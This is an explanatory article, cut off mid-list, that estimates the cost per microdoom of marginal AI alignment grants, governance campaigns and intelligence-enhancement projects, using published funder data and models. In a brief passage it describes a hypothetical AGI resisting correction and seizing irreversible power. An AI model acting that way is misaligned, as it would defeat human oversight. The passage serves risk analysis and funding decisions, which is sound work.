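# Cost-effectiveness estimates comparing intelligence enhancement with marginal alignment and governance grants

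## What is being compared, and in what unit

Cost-effectiveness analysis divides the good a sum of money does by the sum. Global health charities use it routinely because they can count bednets and deaths. Some funders now try to apply it to existential risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the probability that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of their money goes to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and to governance, which works on the laws, institutions and agreements around AI. A minority propose funding ways to make people more intelligent, because they expect more intelligent people to handle AI better. Few published estimates compare both options in one model, and the separate estimates for each usually use different units.

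### One funder's choice

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, faced this choice in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the grants that twelve evaluators recommended to him. They included $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells. The alignment grants included $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings scientists from other fields into alignment research, and $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI. The governance grants included $1,022,000 for the RAND Corporation's Technology and Security Policy Center and $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

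In a sense, the evaluators compared these projects on a common scale. Each estimated how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how far to defer to each evaluator. But these estimates were private judgements with no unit, and the published table lists dollar amounts with no estimate of how much risk each grant removes. The amounts also don't reflect an average opinion, because the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. Two or more evaluators publicly disowned the Ovelle recommendation.

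Other funders make grants of similar size. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $1,557,000 for the running costs of Timaeus, an alignment research group; $775,000 for a laboratory at Berkeley; and $461,069 for an organisation that runs a fellowship in EU technology policy. So the practical question is about the marginal grant, the next sum given to a field on top of what it already receives. Whether alignment research as a whole has been worth its cost is a different question, and it is much easier to answer favourably.

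Enhancement still receives the smaller share of funding. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29.4 million of that year's $34.2 million to AI, and lists fertility among several causes that shared roughly $2 million. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with $2–4 million compared with $10–20 million for its main track. Its stated reason is that enhancement, especially intelligence enhancement, gives humans a way to keep pace with AI economically and ecologically. This goal is broader than producing better alignment researchers, so a model that counts only researchers will leave out part of it.

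### The risk, and what ordinary grants pay for

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, and the resulting system may pursue something other than what they intended. People can often notice and correct this while they are more capable than the system. The worry is about AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at or above the best human level. An AGI whose aims conflicted with human ones might resist correction and gain power that nobody could take back. Heads of major AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund quotes it in its call for applications. The signatories' agreement that the risk deserves attention does not establish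 how large it is.

Alignment grants mostly buy researchers' time, but also computing and training programmes for newcomers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the work as finding out how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight, including when systems become too advanced for today's methods. Its Alignment Project has announced its first 60 awards and £27 million in total support. Governance grants pay for policy research, drafting, convening and the training of officials. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from autumn 2026, offers about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do. Those countries might, for instance, evaluate AI systems independently or help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

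### Routes to higher intelligence

Intelligence enhancement covers any deliberate method of raising human cognitive ability, whether in living adults or future children. These methods differ greatly in cost, how long they take to work, and whom they affect.

Embryo selection is the modest genetic route. A couple using in vitro fertilisation usually has several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and compute a polygenic score, a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant, but they can do no better than the best one they have.

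Strong reprogenetics would remove that limit. *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026), the fullest recent statement of the advocates' position, defines reprogenetics as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices on behalf of their future children. TsviBT's earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), describes how a strong version might work. Scientists would first produce a cell carrying many variants associated with high intelligence, either by editing stem cells or by selecting over repeated rounds of the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. They would then have to put the cell in the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that governs which genes are active, so that a healthy child can develop from it. Nobody fully knows how to do this second step, and the survey calls it the main bottleneck. The goal is to produce many people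 seven standard deviations (SDs) above the mean in ability, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births.

A grant to the fertility company Ovelle could speed up intelligence enhancement even if the company never works on intelligence, because anyone attempting strong reprogenetics would need much of the same biology. According to *What makes a good egg*, an account of Ovelle's approach, the company uses regulatory factors to directly drive epigenetic erasure, meiosis and the growth of ovarian follicles, and it wants its eggs to be safer than natural ones. Its aim is to treat infertility, as its chief scientific officer says in the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*. The link to enhancement is an inference, so an estimate that relies on it needs to include the probability that it holds.

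Adult methods would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, and they would let people decide for themselves. The *Overview* considers editing the genes in adult brain cells, connecting brain regions through implanted electrodes, and transplanting large numbers of neurons. It is pessimistic about all three. Gene editors damage DNA and are hard to deliver, and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, but a major effect would probably need more than a million, and electrodes tend to kill neurons where they are inserted. The survey's summary table of all the methods is labelled "made-up numbers", so its figures are a weak basis for a cost-effectiveness estimate.

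Public-health measures can raise the average ability of a population. Removing lead from paint does this because lead harms children's brains, and it can start now. Tyler Kolota, a commenter on TsviBT's post, estimates that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, spends under $1 per IQ point gained, though he doesn't show a calculation. TsviBT replies that humanity is short of exceptionally able people in particular, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated. Kolota answers that the world may be shorter of people to carry out the ideas it already has. They disagree about how greater ability leads to safety, which cost per IQ point doesn't measure.

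### What the two sides say

Advocates of enhancement think a lack of human insight limits alignment research. They believe the open problems are too hard for the people now alive to solve in the time available, so funding more of the same work achieves very little. TsviBT, who reports about a decade of alignment research, thinks the marginal dollar does much more good in enhancement or in support of a global ban on AGI research.

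Critics answer that enhancement comes too late. A child conceived today will not do research for fifteen to twenty-five years, and AGI may arrive first. They also find the route too indirect, because the child might work on something else. One commenter asks what share of the world's smartest people works on existential risk now.

TsviBT compares enhancement with alignment research, but not with a ban, which is a form of governance and which he calls the top priority in the same post. Enhancement and a ban may even be complements, since a pause in AI development gives enhanced children time to grow up. Treating alignment and governance as a single alternative hides this distinction. The Ovelle grant could be more cost-effective than the one to FAR AI and still be less cost-effective than the one to RAND.

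### Microdooms, basis points, research years and lives

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A programme that lowers that probability from 20% to 19.9999% has averted one microdoom. Because the change is absolute, a fall from 20% to 10% counts the same as a fall from 70% to 60%, although only the first halves the risk. A basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point, is 100 microdooms, and a percentage point is 10,000.

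Some authors quote dollars per basis point and others basis points per billion dollars. One is the other turned upside down:

- cost per microdoom = cost per basis point ÷ 100
- cost per microdoom = $10 million ÷ (basis points per $1 billion)

The figures in the table below come from *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), except the row on present lives, which is plain arithmetic. NunoSempere reviews past estimates of what a basis point is worth, including those of Linch, a contributor to an online discussion, and Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and adds new thresholds.

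| Figure | What it rests on | Cost per microdoom | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere: $5.4 million per basis point | The price at which existing funders could afford to remove all existential risk | $54,000 | 185 |
| Linch: $100 million to $1 billion per basis point | Gut feeling about the available grants | $1 million to $10 million | 1 to 10 |
| $5,000 per present life | The price of a life saved through global health charities | $40 million | 0.25 |
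| Cotra: $200 trillion per world saved | A bar for beating global development work | $200 million | 0.05 |

The rows differ by a factor of several thousand, mostly because they measure different things. NunoSempere distinguishes what averting a catastrophe is worth from what a funder should agree to pay, using headphones as an example. A good pair gave the writer at least $6,000 of value, but paying $6,000 would be foolish because excellent pairs sell for under $500. A comparison of two ways of reducing AI risk should use what a funder should agree to pay, called the benchmark price here, which is the cost of averting one microdoom through an ordinary alignment or governance grant. An enhancement project could cost 700 times the $54,000 threshold per microdoom averted and still look worthwhile against the $40 million row.

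The $54,000 figure is a demanding target, not a measurement of what grants achieve. NunoSempere's range for technical safety research is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom.

Published conversions can also be wrong. NunoSempere cites default settings from a model by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, as a 0.6% reduction in risk for $8–20 billion, and restates this as $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so those inputs give $133–333 million per basis point, about 80 times as much. Either an input or the division is wrong. Using the smaller figure as a benchmark would set an almost impossible standard for enhancement.

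The quality-adjusted research year, or QARY, measures research work, an earlier step than risk reduction. It starts from a year of work by a research scientist, 2,000 hours, and weights it by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the work. The unit seems to suit this comparison because enhancement and alignment grants both produce research, but converting QARYs to microdooms requires an estimate of how much risk one such year removes. The advocates' case depends on that number being close to zero for ordinary researchers and much higher for extraordinary ones. QARYs also leave out most of what a policy group does, as well as anything enhanced people might do to make the world safe other than research. TsviBT is unsure whether that non-research benefit would be the larger one.

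A microdoom can be converted into present lives saved. About 8 billion people are alive, and extinction would kill all of them, so a one-in-a-million cut in its probability saves 8,000 of them in expectation. That figure is an average over possible futures. In nearly all of them the programme makes no difference, and in a very few it saves everyone. The conversion assumes that the catastrophe is extinction, but a permanent dictatorship would also count as existential and might kill far fewer people. The conversion also works best for a catastrophe that comes soon. Enhanced children would avert disasters several decades away, by which time many people now alive will have died of other causes, so counting present lives somewhat favours the programmes that act fastest.

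### Sharing a unit across disagreements

The microdoom's main advantage is that people can use it to compare projects without agreeing on the value of the far future. Someone who expects 10^20 people ever to live and someone who expects 10^40 will disagree enormously about the value of averting extinction. But if the future is worth F and two projects reduce the risk by a and b, the projects are worth F × a and F × b, and their ratio is a/b whatever F is. Two people who agree about a and b will therefore rank the projects the same way.

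This holds as long as neither project changes F, but enhancement might change it. TsviBT thinks reprogenetics would be good even if AI posed no risk, because parents could spare their children disease. Another commenter, titotal, fears that societies would treat the unenhanced as inferiors. Microdooms don't measure either consideration, so a funder who cares about them has to weigh them separately.

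A harder objection concerns how long the dangerous period lasts. A microdoom is a change in total risk, while most projects change the risk in a particular period. For example, a programme might cut the risk of catastrophe this decade from 10% to 9%. If the danger ends with the decade, the programme averts 10,000 microdooms. If the risk is instead 10% in each of ten decades, humanity has only a 39% chance of surviving the other nine (0.9 to the ninth power), so the programme averts about 3,900. With fifty such decades, it averts about 57. People who agree completely about the programme's effect this decade can therefore differ by a factor of 175 about its value.

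That factor does not cancel as F does, because it does not apply equally to every project here. If the period of danger is short, immediate work is valuable and enhancement is useless, since the children grow up after the outcome is decided. If the period is long, protection in any single decade is worth less, and enhanced people have time to make a difference. Two funders can share the microdoom as a unit only if they also state what period they have in mind and how much risk they expect in each part of it.

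### Pricing a person, or pricing a date

Published arguments for enhancement contain two sorts of estimate, and they are easy to confuse because both end in dollars.

In one kind of estimate, the author takes an enhancement method that exists or is assumed to exist, calculates the cost of each additional person with a given gain in ability, and estimates what such people would contribute. This approach suits lead removal and embryo selection, because a funder who pays for another thousand treatments gets roughly another thousand people with the gain.

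The other sort of estimate values getting the technology sooner. Strong reprogenetics does not exist, so a grant towards it produces no enhanced children, only some chance that the technology arrives earlier than it otherwise would have. TsviBT's central estimate, which is of this sort, is that having the technology in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "like a percentage point or something", even for someone who thinks AGI will probably come within fifteen years. TsviBT warns in the post that some assumptions behind the figure are questionable.

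Mixing the two produces large errors. If a $10 million research programme brings a technology forward by one year, and parents use it for a million children over the following decades, dividing the cost by the number of children gives $10 per enhanced child. That figure is meaningless, because nearly all of those children would have had the enhancement anyway. An estimate for the programme should count only the extra year of use. It can leave out the clinic's bills if parents or insurers pay them, whereas an estimate per person has to include whatever the funder pays for each treatment.

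TsviBT's post gives a benefit for ten years of acceleration, one percentage point, but no cost. One percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, or 1,000 for each year of acceleration if each year counts equally. At the $54,000 threshold, a million-dollar grant has to avert between 18 and 19 microdooms, so it would need to bring strong enhancement forward by about a week, which sounds achievable. If the true benefit is a hundredth of a percentage point, the same grant would need to bring enhancement forward by nearly two years, which sounds like a lot for a million dollars in biotechnology.

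### The general equation

Both sorts of estimate, and ordinary grants too, fit one equation. In words, the benefit per dollar is the value of earlier arrival, times the chance that the technology works and people use it, times the chance that it changes the outcome, times the net sign, divided by the cost. In symbols:

B = (A × U × O × N) / C

A is the risk, in microdooms, that humanity would face during the years gained. Enhanced people would remove all of this risk if everything went well. A depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in a given year if it has not happened yet. U is the chance that the method works and that enough parents or patients use it. O is the chance that the people it produces then make the difference between catastrophe and survival. C is the amount the funder spends.

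N, the net sign, ranges from −1 to 1 to account for the possibility that enhancement makes matters worse, for instance because very able people speed up AI development. If help and harm would be equally large, N is the probability of help minus the probability of harm. N is 0.5 if the chance of help is 75% and the chance of harm is 25%, and 0.2 if the chances are 60% and 40%.

To estimate the value of additional enhanced people, A is replaced with the risk that a given number of them could remove. For an alignment grant, A becomes the risk that the research would remove if it succeeded, and U becomes the chance that it succeeds and AI developers adopt it. The factors have to stay distinct in every version. For example, TsviBT's percentage point seems to estimate the whole numerator, so multiplying it by U and O would count the same doubts twice.

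In an invented example, the hazard rate is 0.2 percentage points a year and a $30 million programme gains ten years, so A is 20,000 microdooms. If U is 0.3, O is 0.1 and N is 0.5, the programme averts 300 microdooms in expectation, at $100,000 each. The break-even cost, the most a funder could spend on enhancement and still match ordinary grants, is those 300 microdooms multiplied by the benchmark price. With $54,000 as a stand-in for that price, the break-even cost is about $16 million, which is less than the programme's $30 million cost. If the chance that enhancement helps falls from 75% to 60%, the break-even cost drops to $6.5 million, and at 50% it is zero.

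## What a marginal alignment research grant buys

Nobody can observe a grant preventing a catastrophe, so the benchmark price has to come from a model. The usual method is to guess how much the whole field of AI safety lowers the risk, then work out how much one more person adds to that reduction. Dividing the person's cost by the reduction they add gives a price per unit of risk reduced.

### One more researcher

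One simple model assumes diminishing returns. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that a field of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that the reduction rises with the logarithm of the number of people. One more career then averts

0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496

which is 49 microdooms, rounding down.

Because the model is logarithmic, every doubling of the field reduces risk by the same amount, about 1.2 percentage points. This gives odd results when the field is small. The second person ever to work on AI safety averts as much risk as the last 50,000 of the 100,000. The first 350 people have already cut the risk by about 10 points, so anyone who doubts that such a small field achieved so much would also find the estimate of 49 too high. The estimate depends little on the ideal field size, falling only to 35 if that size is 10 million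 instead of 100,000.

A Pareto model allows for differences between researchers. It assumes that the 350 people together reduce risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them produce nine-tenths of the reduction. The median researcher then averts 31 microdooms. The mean is 286, which is higher than the 269 averted by a researcher at the 90th percentile. A funder who can't tell the best researchers from the rest would get the mean over very many grants, but a typical single grant would achieve about a tenth of that.

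The simplest model is linear. If growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 points of risk, each new person averts about 10 microdooms.

The Pareto mean describes people already in the field, but a marginal grant funds an additional person. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* raises this problem with its estimate, which divides a 10% chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster by the number of researchers. 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have, so each of the second 500 adds less than the average. Of the three models, only the logarithmic one accounts for these diminishing returns, so it is the best starting point for a marginal grant despite its odd behaviour at small sizes.

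### A larger field, and a price in dollars

The figure of 350 now understates the size of the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in other work such as governance. The same analyst's figure for 2022 was 400.

Even 1,100 is probably too low. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. The wiki page *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of "several thousand people", including researchers at AI companies and universities. Publication data also suggest an undercount, since tracked safety organisations or funders were involved in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. Nobody has done a proper census, and the figure of 3,000 used below is one reading of "several thousand".

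| People in the field | Microdooms averted by one more career | Cost per microdoom, at $4 million a career |
|---|---|---|
| 350 (the original input) | 49 | $82,000 |
| 1,100 (the 2025 count) | 15.8 | $250,000 |
| 3,000 (with companies and universities) | 5.8 | $690,000 |

The $4 million is also an assumption. It would pay for thirty years at about $133,000 a year, or eight years at $500,000. Thirty years is too long for most careers if AGI is near, but $133,000 a year can be far too low for a strong research scientist, so the two errors partly cancel.

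The logarithmic model reduces to a formula that works for other people's inputs as well:

cost per microdoom = career cost × people in the field × 0.69 / microdooms averted by doubling the field

(0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.) The price rises in proportion to headcount, so published prices should include a date. An estimate that was right for a field of 400 people would be too low by a factor of nearly three for a field of 1,100, if nothing else had changed.

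### What doubling the field is worth

Career cost and headcount are each uncertain by a factor of perhaps three. The value of a doubling is much more uncertain, and there are no direct data on it.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a calculation by a university freshman choosing a career, assumes that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of whatever risk there is, the low end of a 5–10% range taken from a forum comment. At the calculation's default 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe, a doubling averts 375 microdooms. The freshman had credited that probability to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. At 25%, a doubling averts 12,500 microdooms, almost exactly what the logarithmic model assumes. Assuming 3,000 people and $4 million per career, averting a microdoom costs $22 million at the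 lower probability and $670,000 at the higher one. Both models rest on guesses, so their close match at 25% is not evidence for either.

The same calculation counts only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional, because someone else might have filled the post. This raises the $690,000 above to $2.3 million. The 30% is also a judgement, and it may be too low. Applications to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of people doing research grows 1.25-fold. If many capable applicants are waiting for a paid place, a grant adds a researcher when it creates a new place, but not when it covers a salary another funder would have paid.

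A more detailed model comes from Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. Their main subject is food production after a catastrophe that blocks the sun, and AI safety is the comparison. Using the averages of their inputs, the AI part works like this:

- AI threatens about 5.4% of the value of humanity's future.
- About 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and doubling the work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios, or about 1,600 microdooms.
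- One more researcher therefore averts about 4.6 microdooms. Each also draws others into the field, so that 2.3 people join in all, which raises the figure to 10.5.
- A career costs $6 million, so a microdoom costs about $570,000.

The third step is generous because, as the paper concedes, somebody has to pay the extra recruits. Excluding those recruits, the price is $1.3 million. If the field also has 3,000 people instead of 500, the price is nearly $8 million.

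Denkenberger and colleagues draw every input at random thousands of times instead of relying on averages, and 90% of their results lie between $100,000 and $50 million per microdoom, a range with a geometric midpoint of about $2.2 million. Much of the spread comes from the value of a doubling, which they put at between 0.1% and 10% of the bad scenarios. The authors are associated with research on resilient foods, which looks better by comparison if AI safety is expensive, though two of the four have also published on AI safety.

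### Counting research years instead

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) avoids the value of a doubling by stopping at research output. It and a companion model for student programmes count QARYs. For each participant, the model multiplies together the following and adds up the result over a career of up to sixty years:

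research time × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI

Scientist-equivalence is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student. Relevance is 1 for work on adversarial robustness (making systems resist inputs designed to fool them) and 10 for work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model). The time discount is 20% per year, so a year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

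| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One strong scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
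| One strong PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The estimate in the top row looks far too good. The model counts people who stayed at the social for more than five minutes and assumes that the event very slightly shifted what they worked on for years afterwards. Across many careers, including those of professors, this adds up to 150 research years. Center for AI Safety staff estimated the size of the shift by asking practitioners and adjusting their answers, and they say this is not a robust way to estimate something so important. They suggest comparing participants' research records with those of a control group. A funder with $1 million also can't buy two hundred such socials at the same rate. The row for the scientist is closer to what a marginal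 research grant pays for.

The scientist's 84 QARYs start from a year of work by someone with ten times the average ability on a topic with ten times the standard relevance. That makes 100, which small deductions for time and productivity reduce to 84. A reader who went through the published code found every ability setting equal to one, and asked where the tenfold multiplier came in. If the multiplier doesn't belong there, the scientist is worth about 8 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and falls below the PhD student's listed figure, which contains the same multiplier. For the programmes aimed at professionals, the model explicitly sets everyone's ability to one. The most detailed public model of research output therefore assumes its ability multiplier, although ability is what enhancement would change.

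The Center gives no rate for converting QARYs into microdooms. If a thirty-year career by the strong scientist averts the 5.8 microdooms estimated by the logarithmic model, one year averts about 0.19, and at $500,000 a year, averting a microdoom costs about $2.6 million. At the same exchange rate, the conference social would avert microdooms for about $15,000 each. Field-building may well be more cost-effective, but the 170-fold gap depends almost entirely on the practitioners' guesses about that slight shift.

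### Published prices and their dates

| Estimate | Date | Cost per microdoom |
|---|---|---|
| Linch | 2021 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 2022 | $2.2 million (90% range $100,000 to $50 million) |
| NunoSempere | July 2026, but built years earlier | $267,000 (median) |
| Impact List | July 2026 | $1.2 million |

Linch was answering a forum question about the dollar value of a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. Another respondent assumed that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and worked backwards to $340,000–$3.4 million per microdoom. The respondent called this method wrong because it starts from the conclusion.

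NunoSempere divides the field's past spending by the reduction in existential risk it has achieved. The inputs are a headcount of 300 to 10,000 people, a cost of $70,000–$150,000 per person per year for three to seven years, and an assumed risk reduction of 0.01% to 2% so far. The headcount is based on a 2022 estimate. Because the result is an average over the field's history, it probably overstates the cost-effectiveness of the next grant.

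From one set of guesses, the same model gives very different costs per microdoom depending on which average is used. The median is $267,000. The mean is $938 million, because a few simulated worlds in which the field achieved almost nothing dominate the calculation. A funder who wants the most expected risk reduction should average the microdooms bought per dollar and then take the reciprocal, which gives about $74,000.

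*Introducing Impact List* presents a website that ranks philanthropists by the expected good of their donations. The $1.2 million is the site's figure for AI safety, as quoted by a commenter. Language models did most of the research behind the site's estimates, and the site's creator reviewed some of it. That research drew heavily on existing work by effective altruists, so the $1.2 million isn't independent support for the older estimates. The site's estimates also don't separate average from marginal effectiveness. The commenter compared the $1.2 million with a median of $2.5 million for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety. The $2.5 million traces back to the AI model in the resilient-food research, where the middle of the published range is $2.2 million.

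*Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* uses 3.95 basis points per $1 billion, which also works out to $2.5 million. That figure covers all of the effective altruism community's spending on the long-term future and catastrophic risks, so it is not a second measurement of alignment research.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 threshold of 1.5 basis points per $1 billion equals $6.7 million per microdoom. A project that beats it does at least ten times as much good per dollar as malaria nets, even counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. A donor can use the threshold to decide when to prefer existential risk to global health, but it doesn't measure what alignment grants achieve. The scenarios behind it are more useful for checking estimates of that. In the scenarios Rethink Priorities considered at least possible, averting a microdoom costs $1.4 million to $50 million,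 after allowing for a chance of backfiring. It called scenarios of about $180,000 or less implausible. The logarithmic model's original $82,000 and NunoSempere's $54,000 threshold are both in that range.

### What a funder would be willing to pay

Several of the largest figures in circulation, including Ajeya Cotra's $200 trillion per world saved, measure the value of averting a catastrophe. Cotra's figure came from a search for something that could absorb very large sums, with research on faster responses to new pathogens as the example. Cotra treated it as a conservative floor and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. It would be wrong to use it as the price of alignment research, because it is a bar for spending and concerns another cause.

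*Speedrun*, a short evaluation from Rethink Priorities, estimates that pilot projects for resilient food would avert microdooms for about $2.6 million each, and compares this with a funding bar of $5 million. Only the first figure is a cost estimate, and it too is for a cause other than alignment research.

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, asks what share of income a society should give up to lower a one-time risk of extinction. If s is that share, the best choice satisfies

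s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and V is 180, which corresponds to the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life, the right-hand side is 1.8%. In the full model's baseline case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. The average across 10 million runs with random inputs is 8.1%, and the best amount is zero in a third of the runs.

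Jones has to assume how much risk mitigation spending removes. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a full year of GDP would remove half of that removable risk, which is 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 microdooms. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so removing each microdoom costs nearly $12 billion. Almost any project would look worth funding to a philanthropist who used that figure as a benchmark.

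The January 2025 draft also seems to contain a units error, because its equation appears to treat ten years of spending as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years uses 1.6 years of GDP, but by the draft's own valuation, removing all the reducible risk is worth only 0.6 years of GDP. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones claims only that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. Even if that is right, it supports larger budgets but doesn't show what the next alignment grant buys.

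### A benchmark for late 2026

A defensible cost estimate for late 2026 is $300,000 to $10 million per microdoom, with $1.5 million as a working figure. In the other common unit, that is 1 to 33 basis points per $1 billion, with a working figure of 6.7.

The bottom of the range uses the logarithmic model without adjustment, counts only people in dedicated safety organisations (the 2025 count plus a year's growth), and assumes that every grant creates an additional researcher. The top is a little above the result of putting 3,000 people into the resilient-food paper's AI model and leaving out the extra recruits. The working figure is near the middle on a logarithmic scale and close to Impact List's. It is a judgement, and $1 million or $3 million would also be easy to defend.

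At $1.5 million per microdoom, the $919,000 grant to FAR AI averts about 0.6 microdooms. The full range of cost estimates gives between 0.09 and 3. Using $1.5 million instead of the $54,000 stand-in also raises the break-even cost of the hypothetical enhancement programme that averts 300 microdooms from $16 million to $450 million.

The range is wide mostly because the estimates above of the value of doubling the field run from 375 to 12,500 microdooms, and no experiment could settle which is closer to the truth. Part of that disagreement is about how large the AI risk is, so it partly cancels when a funder assumes the same risk for alignment and enhancement. It may not cancel when a funder takes a pessimistic alignment price from one source and an optimistic enhancement estimate from another. The rest of the width comes from uncertainty about who counts as a safety researcher, how much they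 cost, and whether a grant adds anyone. Headcount will also become a poorer measure as AI systems do more of the research.

The range does not account for the possibility that alignment research does harm. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes that much past safety work made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Another cites Rethink Priorities' default settings for a small alignment project, which give a 70% chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. If help and harm would be equally large, the net sign is 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3), and the working price rises from $1.5 million to $3.75 million. An enhancement estimate that includes its own net sign should be compared with this higher figure.

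## What a marginal governance grant buys

The alignment benchmark of $1.5 million per microdoom divides the effect of a whole field among the people in it. That method suits policy work badly because the largest effects of such work come from yes-or-no decisions. A campaign that persuades 45% of a legislature may not change the law, while a weaker campaign may change it if the vote is closer. Much of a governance grant's expected value therefore comes from a small chance of changing a decision.

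### From a grant to a law to less risk

For a grant that supports a particular measure, the benefit is a product:

microdooms averted = P × E × R × (1 − W)

P is the amount by which the grant raises the probability that the measure passes. E is the chance that the government then enforces it, and R is the reduction in existential risk, in microdooms, if it does. W is the share of that reduction that would have happened anyway, because companies would have adopted the practice voluntarily or a similar law would have passed later.

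Take an invented example. A $5 million campaign supports a national law that makes developers submit their most powerful AI models to independent tests before release. The campaign raises the chance of passage from 30% to 31%, the chance of serious enforcement is 40%, enforcement would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points (1,000 microdooms), and half of that would have happened anyway. The campaign averts

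0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 2 microdooms

which is 0.4 microdooms per $1 million, or $2.5 million each. The alignment benchmark buys 0.67 per $1 million.

E is easy to overestimate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, points out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social media, has led to barely any strong enforcement. The writer fears the same for the EU's AI Act.

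R varies far more because it depends on the measure. The same essay cites safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard as it does now, and about 19% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. The difference is 26 percentage points, or 260,000 microdooms, which is 260 times the R in the example. He earlier estimated the risk under the agreement at 7%, so the R implied by Greenblatt's estimates has fallen by about a third.

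### Estimates for institutions, a candidate and a ban

One landscape analysis estimated the value of improving powerful institutions, such as the Executive Office of the US President. It assumed that about $100 million a year for ten years would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, which is $100,000 per microdoom. A commenter noted that the model counted effects over a century and asked whether the spending also lasted that long. If it did, the total would be $100 billion for ten institutions, or about $10 million per microdoom.

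The analysts replied that they meant a single commitment of $100 million to each institution, so the lower price was the right one if their estimates were of the right order of magnitude. They had built the model to rank institutions, and advised taking its absolute numbers with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". The commenter still found the result optimistic. As the commenter understood the model, the money would halve the existential risk from the Executive Office, and only 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway. According to *Stop donating to AI safety research* (2026), the AI industry spent more than $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025. It is hard to believe that a similar sum, spent once, would halve the risk from the Executive Office for a century.

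The most complete published chain of reasoning from dollars to risk concerns one election. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) urged donations to Bores, a New York state legislator who was running for the US House of Representatives. The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to follow a safety plan and report incidents.

Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and a cost of $300 per additional vote. On those figures, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at $187,500 per point. Neyman counted money given on the campaign's first day as 2.5 times as valuable, because a strong start attracts endorsements, then reduced that value by 10% because opponents might respond. These adjustments bring the cost to about $85,000 per point.

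For the value of a win, Neyman multiplied four guesses:

- Wise rather than unwise US government decisions on AI would lower existential risk by 5 percentage points.
- Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions.
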